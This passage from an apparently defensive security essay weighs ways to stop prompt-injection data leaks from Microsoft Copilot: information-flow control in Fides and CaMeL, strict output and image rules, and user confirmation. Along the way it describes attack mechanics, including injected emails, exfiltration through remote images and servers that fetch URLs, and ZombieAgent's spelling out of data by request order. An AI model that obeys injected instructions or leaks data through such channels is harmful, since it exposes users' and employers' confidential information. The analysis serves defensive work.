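Suppose an employee in the payroll team asks a question and Copilot retrieves a salary file and an email from the attacker. The file's permitted readers are {employee, payroll team}, and the email's are {employee, attacker}. An answer made from both is limited to readers in both sets, which leaves {employee}. Before anything leaves, ordinary software checks whether the recipient is in that set. The attacker is not, so the request fails. The check doesn't depend on recognising the email as malicious, so the attacker can't get past it by rewording the email.

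The check then works only if it identifies the recipient correctly. In EchoLeak the browser contacted a Teams server, which looks like part of the company's own service. The check would have worked only if its designers had known that this server would pass an address on to anybody, and had treated it as equivalent to the public internet. Trusting the server would have repeated the allow-list's mistake. ReLeak's saved file adds another difficulty, because the file has to keep its label in OneDrive and the background software has to respect that label minutes later.

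Two research systems apply the idea to AI agents. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes the first, a planner called Fides. Fides tracks both labels, enforces its rules deterministically and can hide untrusted text from the model that decides what to do next. The researchers tested it on AgentDojo, which simulates work such as email, banking and travel booking, and report that it could complete a broad range of the tasks with security guarantees.

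The other is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich present in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It divides the work between two models:

1. The first model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out.
2. When the program needs something from an outside text, such as a date, it passes the text to a second model, which can extract the date but cannot use any tools.
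3. Separate software runs the program, records where each value came from and checks a policy before any tool receives the value.

A stranger's email can therefore supply a wrong date but cannot add a step to the program. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, while an undefended system completed 84%.

Copilot's users might lose more or less than that. AgentDojo's tasks are mostly actions with a definite outcome, such as a payment or a calendar entry, which fit well into a program written in advance. To answer a question like "what is the latest on the Leeds project?", the model has to read whatever turns up and write freely about it. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL doesn't stop an email from distorting its own summary. In Copilot, the design would prevent the leak only if the policy also covered the display of the answer, including any image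 in it. Such a policy would probably have stopped SearchLeak too. The first model would have trusted the prompt in the link and planned the theft, but the policy check would have found that only the victim was allowed to read the email's title.

Companies would also have to write the policies. A rule that nothing derived from internal data may leave the company is simple, but it would stop an employee from having Copilot draft and send a price quotation to a customer. For each exception, somebody has to decide who may receive what, and many organisations have not decided that for their existing files.

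### Strict rules for output and images

These rules stop data as it leaves Copilot, and they inconvenience ordinary users least. An assistant that answers questions about work rarely needs a picture from an outside server. If Copilot had shown no remote images, or only those from servers that never fetch anything on a caller's behalf, the image-based chains of EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak would all have failed at the last step. Links are harder to give up because people want to follow an answer to its source, which is why Microsoft relaxed link redaction in 2025.

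An assistant restricted to addresses that already appear, complete, in the material behind the answer could not add a secret to an address, but it could still leak data through the order of its requests. The Hacker News describes ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT in which the attacker supplied a ready-made list of addresses, one for each letter and digit, and had the assistant request them in the order that spelled out the data. A six-digit login code would need only six requests. Limiting the number of requests in each answer can slow such leaks, but a short code would fit within most limits that people would tolerate.

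Stopping ReLeak's other two chains requires the same strictness in other places. Background software should not contact outside addresses in a file that Copilot has just created, though this means some previews will be missing and some images won't refresh. A code sandbox needs its network access cut at every layer, including the machine it runs on. Neither measure involves the language model, and neither would inconvenience employees much. The work falls to Microsoft, which has to find every service that will fetch an address for a caller, and check again whenever one of its teams adds a feature.

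SoylentNews' *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails*, a repost of a news article, calls such guardrails "complicated and ad hoc" and attributes them to the industry's failure to make models distinguish instructions from content. The disclosures of 2026 support that description. But a rule that blocks a whole class of exit routes, such as all remote images, is less ad hoc than a filter for one notation, and Microsoft can enforce it without better models.

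### Asking the user

The last defence makes a person approve a risky step. It works best when the step is unusual and the approval request is easy to understand. When a link contains a prompt, the search page could put the text in the search box and wait for the user to press Enter. This would add only one keystroke and would have interrupted SearchLeak at its first step. It could also have interrupted Reprompt and CoSnitch. Some victims would press Enter without reading, but this would still help more than Varonis' advice to inspect links before clicking, since the links led to a genuine Microsoft address and contained the attacker's text in encoded form.

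Against email attacks, the same approach would interrupt employees much more often. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5,000 employees each ask Copilot ten questions a day, and that one answer in five would combine outside email with internal data. Asking for confirmation each time would produce 10,000 requests a day, nearly all about harmless messages. People who keep approving the same request soon stop reading it. Requests for confirmation before Copilot saves a file or runs code would be less frequent, but an employee who had asked for a spreadsheet that morning would see nothing odd in one.

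The wording of the confirmation prompt also matters. An employee needs no training to judge "Send this salary table to attacker.example?" In the Teams variant of EchoLeak, a prompt naming only the server the browser was about to contact would have shown a request to load an image from Microsoft.
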